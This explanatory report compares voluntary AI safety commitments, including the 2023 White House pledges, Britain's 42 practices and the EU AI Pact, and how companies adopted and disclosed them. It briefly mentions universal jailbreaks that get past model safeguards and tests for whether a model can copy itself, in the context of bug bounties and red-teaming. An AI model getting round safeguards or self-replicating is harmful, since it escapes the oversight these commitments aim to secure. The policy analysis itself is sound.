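# Which voluntary safety commitments AI developers adopt, and why

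## What it means to adopt a voluntary safety commitment

A voluntary safety commitment is a company's promise to guard against harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in some way that the law does not require. Most of these commitments come from developers, the companies that train AI models, but some are also open to companies that only use AI. Since 2023, governments and occasionally other bodies have drawn up lists of safety measures and invited companies to adopt them. Each list is a menu, and each measure on it is an item. A company may adopt all, some or none of the items.

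Much of AI safety policy relies on voluntary commitments because there is still fairly little law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes most efforts to manage AI risk as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. The European Union, with its AI Act, is the clearest exception. In the United States, the companies that signed the first commitments in 2023 intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). An executive order of June 2026 still relied on voluntary action. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), it asked companies to submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before general release,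 reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying.

It can also make sense to seek promises before laws. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that it is hard to write good rules for harms that nobody understands well yet, and that lawmakers have some evidence that a practice works if companies have already tried it. Airlines, for example, first adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and federal aviation rules later built on them. Promises can also gain legal force indirectly. A court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, so skipping a measure that most of the industry has adopted can count against a company.

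Wildeford also sees weaknesses in voluntary commitments. A company can withdraw at any time, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and rivals that spend less on safety may gain an advantage over companies that keep their commitments. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would contribute to regulation or block it, which is still a fair question.

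The main menus, in order of date:

- July 2023: seven companies sign eight commitments to the White House, and nine more follow by July 2024.
- October 2023: Britain publishes a list of 42 safety practices.
- February 2024: technology companies sign an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections.
- May 2024: 16 companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
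- September 2024: the White House obtains pledges against AI-made sexual images.
- September 2024: the EU names more than 100 signatories of its AI Pact.
- December 2024: Chinese developers sign safety commitments of their own.
- July 2025: the EU publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI models.
- February 2026: developers sign a short pledge at a summit in New Delhi.
- September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
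- December 2026: King Charles and several AI companies present the Dumfries House principles.

These documents differ a lot in legal weight. The EU code helps a company show that it complies with a binding law. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the Dumfries House principles are not intended to prescribe any system of regulation.

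The items on the list overlap, and a few terms recur. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do harm or fail. For example, a biologist might try to get it to give instructions for growing a pathogen. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so companies often commit to protecting them from thieves and disloyal staff. A safety framework is a document a company publishes to explain which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

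### Four designs

A company's signature reveals more about what it wants if it could choose individual commitments. The White House commitments of 2023 were a fixed package. All 16 companies accepted the same eight commitments, so their signatures don't show which ones they wanted. The package also suited some companies badly. Wang and colleagues point out that companies which largely do not develop models still promised to guard model weights. The 2024 pledges on sexual images partly avoided this problem, since Meta and Microsoft, for instance, took on different obligations to match the platforms they run.

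The EU AI Pact combines core measures with optional ones. Bug's *Preko stotinu potpisnika dobrovoljnog europskog Pakta o umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian news report, lists three core measures: adopting a strategy for governing AI, identifying which of the company's systems are likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, and improving staff's understanding of AI. More than half of the signatories added others, such as human oversight or labels on deepfakes. These optional measures are more interesting because a company could leave them out and still sign. Britain's list has no compulsory measures.

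A company can sign one chapter of the EU code of practice while refusing another. Its choices also show its preferences, though only between whole chapters.

At the Seoul summit, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework and decided most of its content itself, within a broad outline. Wildeford describes a rush of new frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025, including ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Counting published frameworks is not very informative, since a vague framework counts as much as a demanding one.

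### Four stages

Adoption has four stages, which studies measure separately. Signing means the company puts its name to a commitment. Acting means it does what it promised. Disclosing means it publishes evidence of what it did. Being checked means someone outside the company has tested that evidence. The strongest form of checking is an external audit, in which the outsider gets access to non-public material.

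Bug bounties show how much adoption can differ between stages. Software companies have long used these schemes to pay outsiders who find security holes. In the White House package, companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses in their AI systems, including unsafe behaviour, or to add those systems to their existing bug bounties. All 16 companies signed, so adoption at the first stage is 100%.

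Companies then took different steps. Adobe extended its existing scheme to Firefly, its image generator. Amazon accepts reports about generative AI through its existing programme for vulnerability research. Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its models and later expanded it to cover universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards across many topics at once.

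All of that is known because the companies published it, and Wang and colleagues were in effect measuring disclosure. They broke each commitment into narrow yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 for the answers. The bounty commitment became two indicators, one for setting up a new scheme and one for extending an old one. The average score was 34.4%, which is probably too low, because the White House wording offered the two as alternatives and a company that kept its promise by doing only one scored 50%. Eight of the 16 companies scored at least one point, and the other eight scored zero.

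A score of zero means only that the search found insufficient public evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish such evidence except under the commitment on public reporting. Some of the eight may have run private bounty schemes. But a bounty works by attracting reports, so a company has good reason to advertise it, and Wang and colleagues therefore found the low scores surprising. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty but got no point because it did not state that the scheme covered its AI systems.

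No one in this study reached the fourth stage. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so even a full score depends on what the company says about itself. To check a bounty properly, an outsider would need to see which reports the company received, which it paid for and whether it fixed the flaws.

Other commitments fall short at different stages. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 endorsed independent audits of their safety controls, but had yet to act on this by December, when, The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Adobe red-teams Firefly internally but disclosed too little about it, leaving unclear which risks it tests for, and scored zero on that indicator. Silence about how model weights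 are protected may even be sensible, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Safety frameworks are public by definition, and they usually fall short at the last stage. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* includes among its key findings that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders have difficulty verifying it.

Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the US government would share its procedure for vetting new models only with companies that might take part. A company could therefore have its models checked while the public learned almost nothing about the test.

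A company can also carry out a commitment without making its models safer. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the 2023 commitments include red-teaming but no explicit rule on how its results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have kept its commitment.

### Cheap and costly measures

A measure is burdensome if it takes much money, staff or computing power, delays a product, exposes the company to liability, or limits what it may do later. Otherwise it is easy. Holding back a finished model until outsiders have tested it is burdensome. Describing what a new model can do is one of the easiest measures, since it also serves as advertising, and all 16 White House signatories did it.

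The same commitment can be harder for some companies to keep than for others. A promise to watermark AI-made images requires nothing of a company that makes no image models. Wang and colleagues gave such companies full marks by default, which is a large part of why watermarking scored highest of the commitments, at 92.2%. The difficulty also changes over time. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to fall short as transparency becomes more burdensome for the companies.

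Whether anyone should believe a promise also depends partly on what the sender would lose by breaking it. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions for which the sender would lose money, reputation or political standing if it failed to make good on them.

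Tying hands means making a public promise, such as a commitment to test models, that carries a penalty only if the company breaks it. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, as when a company builds a large testing facility. Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to let others verify its systems every year. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also count as an installment cost the possible revenue Anthropic gave up by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. Reducible costs come up front but can shrink depending on what the company does next. For example, research into models whose workings people can interpret is expensive at first, but a company may recover some of the money if those models turn out to be easier to fix or sell.

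*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) developed this typology for international relations. In Quek's experiments, each kind of signal could make a promise more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. This suggests that voluntary commitments may add little credibility, because signing one mostly ties hands, and the cost of a breach is low when there is no fine and often nobody checking. Companies are not states, however, so the finding may not fully apply to them.

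In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give two more reasons why a commitment backed by a penalty can fail. The gain from breaking it may grow until it outweighs the penalty, and the people who made it may change their minds or be replaced. They are writing about how the United States could reassure rival governments about powerful AI, but a company is in a rather similar position if its model suddenly pulls ahead of the competition or its founders leave.

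A sender can give some signals without doing anything, a problem that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls fakeability. A company's statement that it takes security seriously is very easy to fake, but a six-month product delay is hard to fake because customers can see that the product is missing.

### Additionality

A company can sign a commitment, act on it, disclose what it did and pass a check, even if it would have done the same things anyway. A commitment has additionality if it leads a company to do something it would not otherwise have done. Suppose ten companies promise to publish a description of what their models can do, and all ten do so, but nine were already doing it. Adoption is 100%, but only one company changed what it did because of the promise. Now suppose that only three of the ten agree to let outsiders inspect their security, and that none of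 the three would otherwise have done so. The promise changed what three companies did, despite adoption of only 30%, and security inspections probably matter more than published descriptions.

High adoption can therefore mean that a menu of commitments lists what companies were already doing. Some of the White House results seem to fit this pattern. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% across all indicators, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the higher scores mostly reflect which companies signed first. Companies also have their own reasons to protect model weights, which Ee and O'Brien call the core intellectual property behind AI systems. Four of the signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices,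 five days after the White House announcement. Five days is too short to set up such a body, so the companies must have been planning it already, perhaps as part of the same negotiations.

AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* makes the same objection to the 2026 accord more bluntly. It claims that every signatory already operated all four of the accord's layers of control: internal controls, a team to verify them, an external auditor and a board committee. That claim seems too strong. If it were true, the December agreement to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year would have been pointless for every signatory. It may still be true of some companies and some layers.

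Measuring additionality requires a record of what each company did before it signed and a reasonable guess at what it would have done without signing. Companies rarely publish that record. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they did for each commitment after a period such as six months, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed. Comparing signatories with other companies is of limited help because companies choose whether to sign, and more careful companies may be more willing to. A commitment might also keep a company from dropping a practice when money is tight, which a before-and-after comparison would record as no change.

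## Two lists that let companies pick: Britain's 42 practices and the EU AI Pact

In October 2023 Britain gave a few companies building the most capable models a list of safety practices to pick from, and researchers scored their answers on each practice. In September 2024 the European Union offered a similar choice to any company that builds or uses AI. More than 230 companies have signed the EU's pledges, but the public summaries don't list how many chose each pledge.

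### Britain's 42 practices

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October, five days before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. "Frontier AI" meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. Officials had also asked leading developers to set out their own safety policies, and the government published seven the same day, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

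Britain's list has 42 practices in nine areas. Security has the most, with eight. Seven cover what the government called responsible capability scaling, in which a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept from a model, which protections it will add as the risk grows, and when it will pause. Six deal with misuse by customers. Model testing, safety research and training data have four each, and sharing information, taking reports of flaws, and identifying AI-made content have three each.

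The UK government called the list a "potential menu" and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination. It also warned that some practices might be infeasible or undesirable. No company signed the list, so researchers can study only what companies did and what they disclosed.

The practices vary widely in scope. One is to let independent outsiders evaluate models, and the government suggested giving them enough time, access to versions without safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Another is only to explore using databases that record what a model has produced.

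Leading companies had already made promises to the White House that July in six of the nine areas. The other three areas, capability scaling, misuse and training data, contain 17 of the 42 practices.

### How six companies scored

Within days the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, published a rapid review. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared every policy except Inflection's with the British list. The team of 15 included AI academics, experts on regulation and technical researchers. A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it perhaps met and 0 for each it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people scored each practice independently.

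| Company | Score | Did well on | Lost most points on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Capability scaling | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Most areas | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Physical security of data centres | Sharing information about models |
| Meta | 48% | Safety research | Security and misuse |

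The differences in the middle of the table are tiny. OpenAI scored about one point out of 84 below Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the difference between "perhaps" and "yes" on one practice. Meta's score is low even on this generous scale, where a policy rated "perhaps" on every practice would have scored 50%.

These scores are based on documents from October 2023 and don't show how the same companies compare today. Anthropic was then the only one of the six with a published policy on capability scaling. DeepMind was still preparing its own, OpenAI had announced a team to write one, and Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's unfinished work. That area was worth 14 points and Anthropic led by about six, so finishing this policy early could account for its whole lead. Many other developers have since published safety frameworks.

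All practices also count equally. Preparing to pause the training of a dangerous model earns 2 points, and so does exploring a database of AI-made content. Security makes up almost a fifth of the total, which should favour companies that have run data centres for decades. It helped Microsoft, but Amazon came fifth because its short policy did not mention model cards (standard summaries of what a model can do and where it fails) or include a commitment to outside audits.

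Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the wording was too broad or vague, and they were probably right. The government's examples of such research include making models more reliable and less likely to state falsehoods. Any company that wants to sell a chatbot will work on those problems, whatever it thinks about safety. Research can be expensive, but the practice sets no minimum, so a company could meet it while spending little.

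The six companies all failed to meet several of the same practices, including letting outsiders examine their training data. The UK government acknowledged that this data is sensitive intellectual property and suggested giving auditors either artificial data with the sensitive parts removed or access that protects privacy. Auditors could still find copyrighted or private material, and the company could end up in court. The audits would also require staff and might reveal trade secrets to rivals.

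Another was to prepare for the worst cases of misuse, including by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. It's harder to see why nobody met this one. A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it can go back to an earlier version at any time. The government wanted companies to rehearse this, decide who could approve it and warn customers that it might happen. Rehearsals cost fairly little. The warning may have put companies off, because few businesses want to build on a product that could be withdrawn suddenly.

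Both of these practices come from areas that the White House commitments had not covered. So do most of the weak spots in the table. Only Amazon lost the bulk of its points entirely in areas where companies had already made promises. The July promises may have prompted companies to develop policies, or the White House package may have mostly described what they were already doing, while the British additions went further. The second explanation seems likelier for much of the gap, because three months is a short time to build a security programme or a research team.

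Companies probably lost some points because of how they read the question. They answered a request framed around nine areas, and the reviewers then marked them on 42 practices. Anthropic seems to have thought the area on data meant its users' data, so it said nothing about auditing its training data. This only partly excuses the companies, since the government had shown them the list before publishing it. But reviewers working only from documents cannot tell whether a company rejected a practice or forgot to write about it.

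### What MIRI thought was missing

Others objected to the list itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI unacceptably dangerous at present. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares, with input from Matthew Gray, judged most of the government's requests fine but called independent risk assessments "glaringly missing". Soares wanted a panel of actuaries with no stake in the companies to estimate how much danger each company was creating, ignoring any good its products might do. Governments could then use the estimates to decide whether to let a company continue.

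Soares's complaint is a little unfair if taken literally, because the British list includes outside testing of models before release and mentions independent audits of whether a company follows its own scaling policy. But Soares is right that the list doesn't include an outsider who adds up the total risk and compares it with a limit the company did not choose for itself. This gap matters because a developer that sets its own limit can set it high.

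Soares also asked what happens after a test reveals a danger that nobody can fix. One careful company might stop while smaller groups not far behind carried on. No company policy can solve that problem, so Soares listed it as a job for governments, along with monitoring advanced chips and limiting computing power.

Soares also had a subtler objection, to the area on safety research. The government spoke of identifying and addressing emerging risks, and Soares took this to mean that a company would watch its models, repair whatever goes wrong and then proceed. If the whole approach to building AI is unsafe, such repairs won't help. Soares would have preferred a request for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), because researchers could then conclude that developers must abandon the approach. Readers who think current methods can be made safe will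 find this objection less persuasive.

Soares and Gray also ranked the six policies, and both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, Amazon fifth and Meta last. The Cambridge reviewers ranked them in nearly the same order, although they checked only whether the policies matched the list, while MIRI asked whether the policies were any good. Soares would have failed all six by that standard. Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents alone. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, but a company that named no figure might have paid more than either. Gray concluded that evaluators would also need to look at track records.

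### The EU's core and its extras

Unlike Britain's list, the EU AI Pact is meant to get companies to follow a law early. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but many of its rules apply only after a delay. The Pact has two parts. One is a network for exchanging advice, which anyone can join and which had 3,265 member organisations by December 2025. The other is a set of voluntary pledges from which companies can choose.

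Every signatory of the EU AI Pact accepts three core pledges, on governance, mapping high-risk systems and staff literacy. The governance strategy should "foster the uptake of AI in the organisation" as well as prepare the organisation for the AI Act (EU AI Office, 2024). The first core pledge is therefore partly a promise to use more AI, which is odd for a safety commitment.

Beyond the core commitments, a signatory can "strive to meet all the other commitments mentioned, or to select specific ones", depending, for instance, on its line of business. It can add more later. TechCrunch called this "pick and mix", according to ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU’s AI Pact*.

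Ten extra commitments are for organisations that develop AI systems, a wider group than those that train models because it includes companies that build products on somebody else's model. They can promise to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them, set standards for the data they train and test on, keep logs, and arrange for humans to oversee high-risk systems. They can also promise to tell customers how to use a system properly, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and make AI-made content detectable. The last two commitments are to give customers the means to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest.

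Seven extra pledges are for companies that use AI. Several, such as those on oversight and labelling, mirror the developers' pledges. Others concern the people affected by the AI. A company can promise to tell someone that AI helped make a decision that harmed them, or to inform workers and their representatives before it uses AI on them at work.

These pledges would all be hard to break, because signatories agree only to "best efforts". A company that cannot meet a pledge by itself may say that it will contribute to meeting it. The extra pledges apply only where they are relevant to future obligations and only as far as feasible. The European Commission says the pledges are not legally binding.

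The Pact also leaves out the models that worried the British government most. The AI Office reserved general-purpose models for a separate EU code of practice, so the Pact contains nothing about dangerous abilities, stolen model weights or pausing development. It applies to some of OpenAI's and Google's products, but hardly at all to the models those products run on.

### Who signed and who stayed out

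Euronews (2024) reported that some 700 companies had shown interest in the EU AI Pact before its launch. The Commission presented the first signatories on 25 September 2024. Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* put their number at 115. They came from banking, healthcare, telecoms and car-making as well as IT, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). By December 2025, the Pact had more than 230 signatories.

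Most signatories, including IKEA, Porsche and Brittany Ferries, are not in the business of training large models. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reports that 63% of signatories are in the EU and 23% are in the United States. It also reports that 63% both provide and use AI systems, 18% only use them and 14% only provide them.

Among the companies that train large models, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the AI Pact. Meta, Apple, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and Nvidia were still not on the Commission's list in July 2026. Morucci (2024), in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*, noted that Meta and Apple were missing at the launch. Meta said then that it might join later. The European Audiovisual Observatory linked the refusals of Meta, Apple and X to their scepticism about the EU's AI laws,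 and quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that private companies were entitled to make their own decisions.

Scepticism about the law may explain why Meta did not sign the Pact, but signing is a poor general guide to which companies care about safety. Anthropic came first on the British list and did not sign, while Amazon came fifth and did. The Pact has little about general-purpose models, so a developer that mainly sells access to them may not have thought signing was worth the trouble, although OpenAI was in much the same position and signed.

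### What the progress reports reveal

Signatories agreed to report on their progress after twelve months, and the AI Office had received 105 reports by December 2025. That is fewer than half the number of signatories, but many had joined too recently for a report to be due. The 105 may have come mainly from the original 115 signatories, in which case nearly all of those whose reports were due had submitted them, but the Commission has not said who reported.

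The European Commission's claims about the results are less convincing. It states that all signatories have started internal processes to meet the core pledges, but it had reports from fewer than half of them and does not explain how it knows about the rest. Starting a process could also mean as little as holding a meeting.

The only figure for the optional pledges is that more than half of signatories took at least some of them. The Commission gave the same figure in September 2024, when there were half as many signatories. It is also unclear what the figure counts. The anniversary announcement describes the extra measures as including human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency about AI-made content, which are all among the 17 optional pledges. But the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* says the same half went further by sharing literacy training, helping small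 companies and adapting their data-protection procedures, none of which is an optional pledge. A company that ran a free course for start-ups might therefore count as having gone beyond the core without adopting any of the optional pledges.

There is no public count of how many signatories made each pledge, such as human oversight, so the Pact can show very little about which commitments companies prefer. The Commission could probably fix this easily, because signatories agreed in the text to let the AI Office publish which commitments they intended to meet. The text also doesn't provide for any outside check on the reports.

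A few companies have filled the gap themselves. Atlassian (2025), which makes software for teams at work, listed five pledges: the core three, plus telling business customers how its AI works and making sure that users know when they encounter AI. It then published a progress report, *From Pledges to Practice*. OpenAI says in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) that it signed the three core commitments, and it names no others.

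### Cost or relevance

The three core pledges require little of companies. A governance strategy mostly takes staff time. Training may even save more time than it takes: *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026), written by an employee of a signatory, mentions London School of Economics research in which workers saved about five hours a week with AI tools alone and eleven with training as well. Mapping high-risk systems is the most awkward pledge, because it creates a record that stricter rules apply to those systems. But companies need only do it as far as feasible, and the law will eventually make them determine whether those rules apply anyway.

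The extras vary much more in how much they burden a company. Telling people they are talking to a chatbot takes a line of text, and instructions for customers are ordinary product documentation. Logs cost more to keep, and they can become evidence against the company when something goes wrong. Human oversight requires staff for as long as a system runs. A person who learns that AI contributed to a refused loan may well appeal, and a works council that hears about a new monitoring system may want to negotiate.

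If companies chose the pledges that cost least, many would pick notices and documentation, and few would pick explanations of harmful decisions. If they chose the pledges most relevant to their business, banks would pick the explanations and makers of image generators would pick watermarks. Counting how many companies of each type chose each pledge could help tell which pattern holds.

The two known cases don't settle the question. Atlassian's extra pledges were easy to fulfil, but they also suited a company whose business customers must comply with the Act themselves. OpenAI's case is more informative. It listed only the core commitments, although the pledge to make AI-made content detectable was plainly relevant to its image generators and it was already contributing to technical standards for proving where content comes from. It said that literacy, adoption and governance were the right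 priorities for spreading the gains of AI, which explains why it chose the core commitments but not why it left out the others. Perhaps it didn't want to promise publicly to do what it was already doing, because a promise would make it harder to stop.

The British scores are better evidence, and they suggest that companies' choices depended on how burdensome each practice was. All six companies train models on huge amounts of data, so outside scrutiny of that data was relevant to all of them, but none met the practice. Microsoft and Amazon did well on protecting their infrastructure, which they had already spent years defending for other reasons. Meta lost points on security and misuse, where meeting the practices would have meant giving up a central part of its strategy, publishing its model weights for anyone to download. Those practices are less relevant to a company that gives its models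 away and can't recall them, but Meta chose to release its models that way.

A further problem with the Pact is that most of what it contains is due to become compulsory, so what it adds is largely earlier compliance. The European Commission says that many signatories sped up their plans, often after exchanges with other companies. This is some evidence of a real effect, though it comes from the companies' own reports. Lam describes companies that relied on their existing data protection and cybersecurity teams, which made the pledges easier to keep but also suggests that part of the work would have happened anyway.

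In May 2026, EU governments and members of the European Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as biometrics from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *EU popušta tehnološkim divovima i odgađa primjenu AI Akta*, a report in the Croatian business magazine Lider. The rules for high-risk systems built into products were postponed to August 2028. The signatories had a small part in this, since they had told the Commission about the financial burden of complying, and it used their feedback in drafting the proposal. Their pledges run until the relevant rules apply, so the delay also extends them. A company that mapped its high-risk systems in 2025 to prepare for August 2026 now has 16 more months in which only a best-efforts promise obliges it to keep the map up to date.

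## The White House commitments of 2023: signed whole, kept in part

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made the same commitments on 12 September, and Apple joined on 26 July 2024. Companies adopted this list as a whole, unlike the British and European lists.

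The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action and said an executive order was on its way. The next administration rescinded that order but left the commitments in place.

### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in three pages:

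1. Red-team models, using both staff and outside experts, for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments, and join a forum that develops safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders for reporting flaws.
5. Mark AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them.
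6. Publish what models can do, where they fail and what people should and shouldn't use them for.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The eighth commitment is hardly a safety measure, since most of these companies wanted to build advanced AI anyway. The others vary widely in precision. The first names five areas to test, including whether a model can copy itself and whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. But under the seventh, companies "commit generally" to things like protecting children, which could mean almost anything. The fifth has no deadline and applies only to systems a company introduces after developing a way to mark content.

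In the July version, commitments that mentioned particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2, the image generator DALL-E 2 and every other model then released. CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4, the best general-purpose system at the time. The companies could therefore keep selling their existing products without red-teaming them.

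It is also unclear whether the threshold was meant to rise over time. If it stayed at the level of July 2023, the leading developers' new models would soon have passed it. If it rose with the industry, a company would be committed to these tests only when it released the most powerful model in the world, which most signatories would rarely or never do.

The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the threshold from the industry's best model to the signing company's own best model. This was a clear improvement, because Adobe or Stability AI might never release anything stronger than GPT-4 and could have signed the July version without promising much about any model. But a small, cheap model that is weaker than the company's best still falls outside the clause, even if far more people use it.

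The September version also added exceptions. Companies have to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to a model's abilities and use, and can share information only as far as their contracts and privacy laws allow. Adobe reasonably doesn't have to check whether an image generator can design a pathogen, but companies decide for themselves which dangers are relevant.

### How the companies scored

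Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators from the White House text. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's main one, such as OpenAI's o1. For Microsoft, they chose Phi-4, which the company developed itself, rather than the OpenAI models it also sells.

Two of the four authors scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies earned about half of the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The actual agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so a gap of one or two points between companies means very little.

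The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Amazon and Meta had 20 each, and no other company had more than 16. In the paper's text, Anthropic and Microsoft tie with OpenAI, but the individual scores don't add up to a tie.

Apple came last with 4 points (13%). It had only five months between signing and the study's cut-off at the end of 2024, while the other companies had at least 15. It also lost points because it described red-teaming by staff and outsiders but not which risks they looked for.

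| Commitment | Average score | Indicator met most often | Indicator met least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | Marking images (15 companies) | Marking sound (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Tests for severe dangers (5) |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Sharing information | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
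| Red-teaming | 35% | Using outside experts (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Tackling society's problems | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Extending an existing bounty (7) | Starting a new one (4) |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Secure storage (4, or 5 with Palantir) | Detecting insider threats (1, or 2 with Palantir) |

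Companies described their models far more often than they published the results of tests for dangers. All 16 companies reported capabilities, and 15 listed forbidden uses. Only five published tests for severe risks such as weapons or child safety, and only five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published adversarial results but no tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A bad test result, unlike a list of capabilities, may put customers off and give future plaintiffs evidence.

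Sharing information followed a similar pattern. Every company earned a point for joining a forum because all 16 belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by a federal agency. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements letting the institute examine their new models before and after release. Testifying to Congress or selling software to an agency did not count. Joining a consortium is much easier than handing over an unreleased model. But the institute had less reason to examine Adobe's models than OpenAI's, so some companies may never have had the chance to sign such an agreement.

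Marking content would have ranked first even without the default points given to eight companies. The other eight averaged about 84%, despite Apple's zero. Many of them were able to use a shared industry standard for recording where content comes from, which Microsoft had helped to found, so much of the work didn't depend on the White House. Without this commitment, the overall average drops from 53% to 47%.

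### Strict and lenient scoring

Some of the lowest scores in the table reflect how the commitments were scored more than what the companies did. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although doing so is not especially burdensome. To earn it, a company had to run a lasting programme that covered the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but its description covered only capabilities. Microsoft had also made a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, which did not qualify because it was a one-off.

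The scoring was more lenient elsewhere. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a single event in 2023. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises and two external ones, and IBM had hired an outside company to test its model, but neither got points for red-teaming because they had published too few details. Cohere also got a point for reporting its model's limitations by listing the languages it supports, while OpenAI did not, although its report on o1 discussed several safety problems.

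Each of these decisions follows from the written criteria, but together they mean that a company could lose several points because of how it described its work. The September signatories were also at a disadvantage because the indicator on red-teaming coverage uses the July wording, which lacks the September exception for irrelevant risks. A company could therefore honour the text it had signed and still score zero on that indicator. This accounts for at most one point per company, far too little to explain their lower scores.

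A point doesn't prove that a company did the work well, either. Meta got one for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of abuse. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The score is for a later model, o1, but a yes-or-no indicator would probably have missed the rushed testing anyway.

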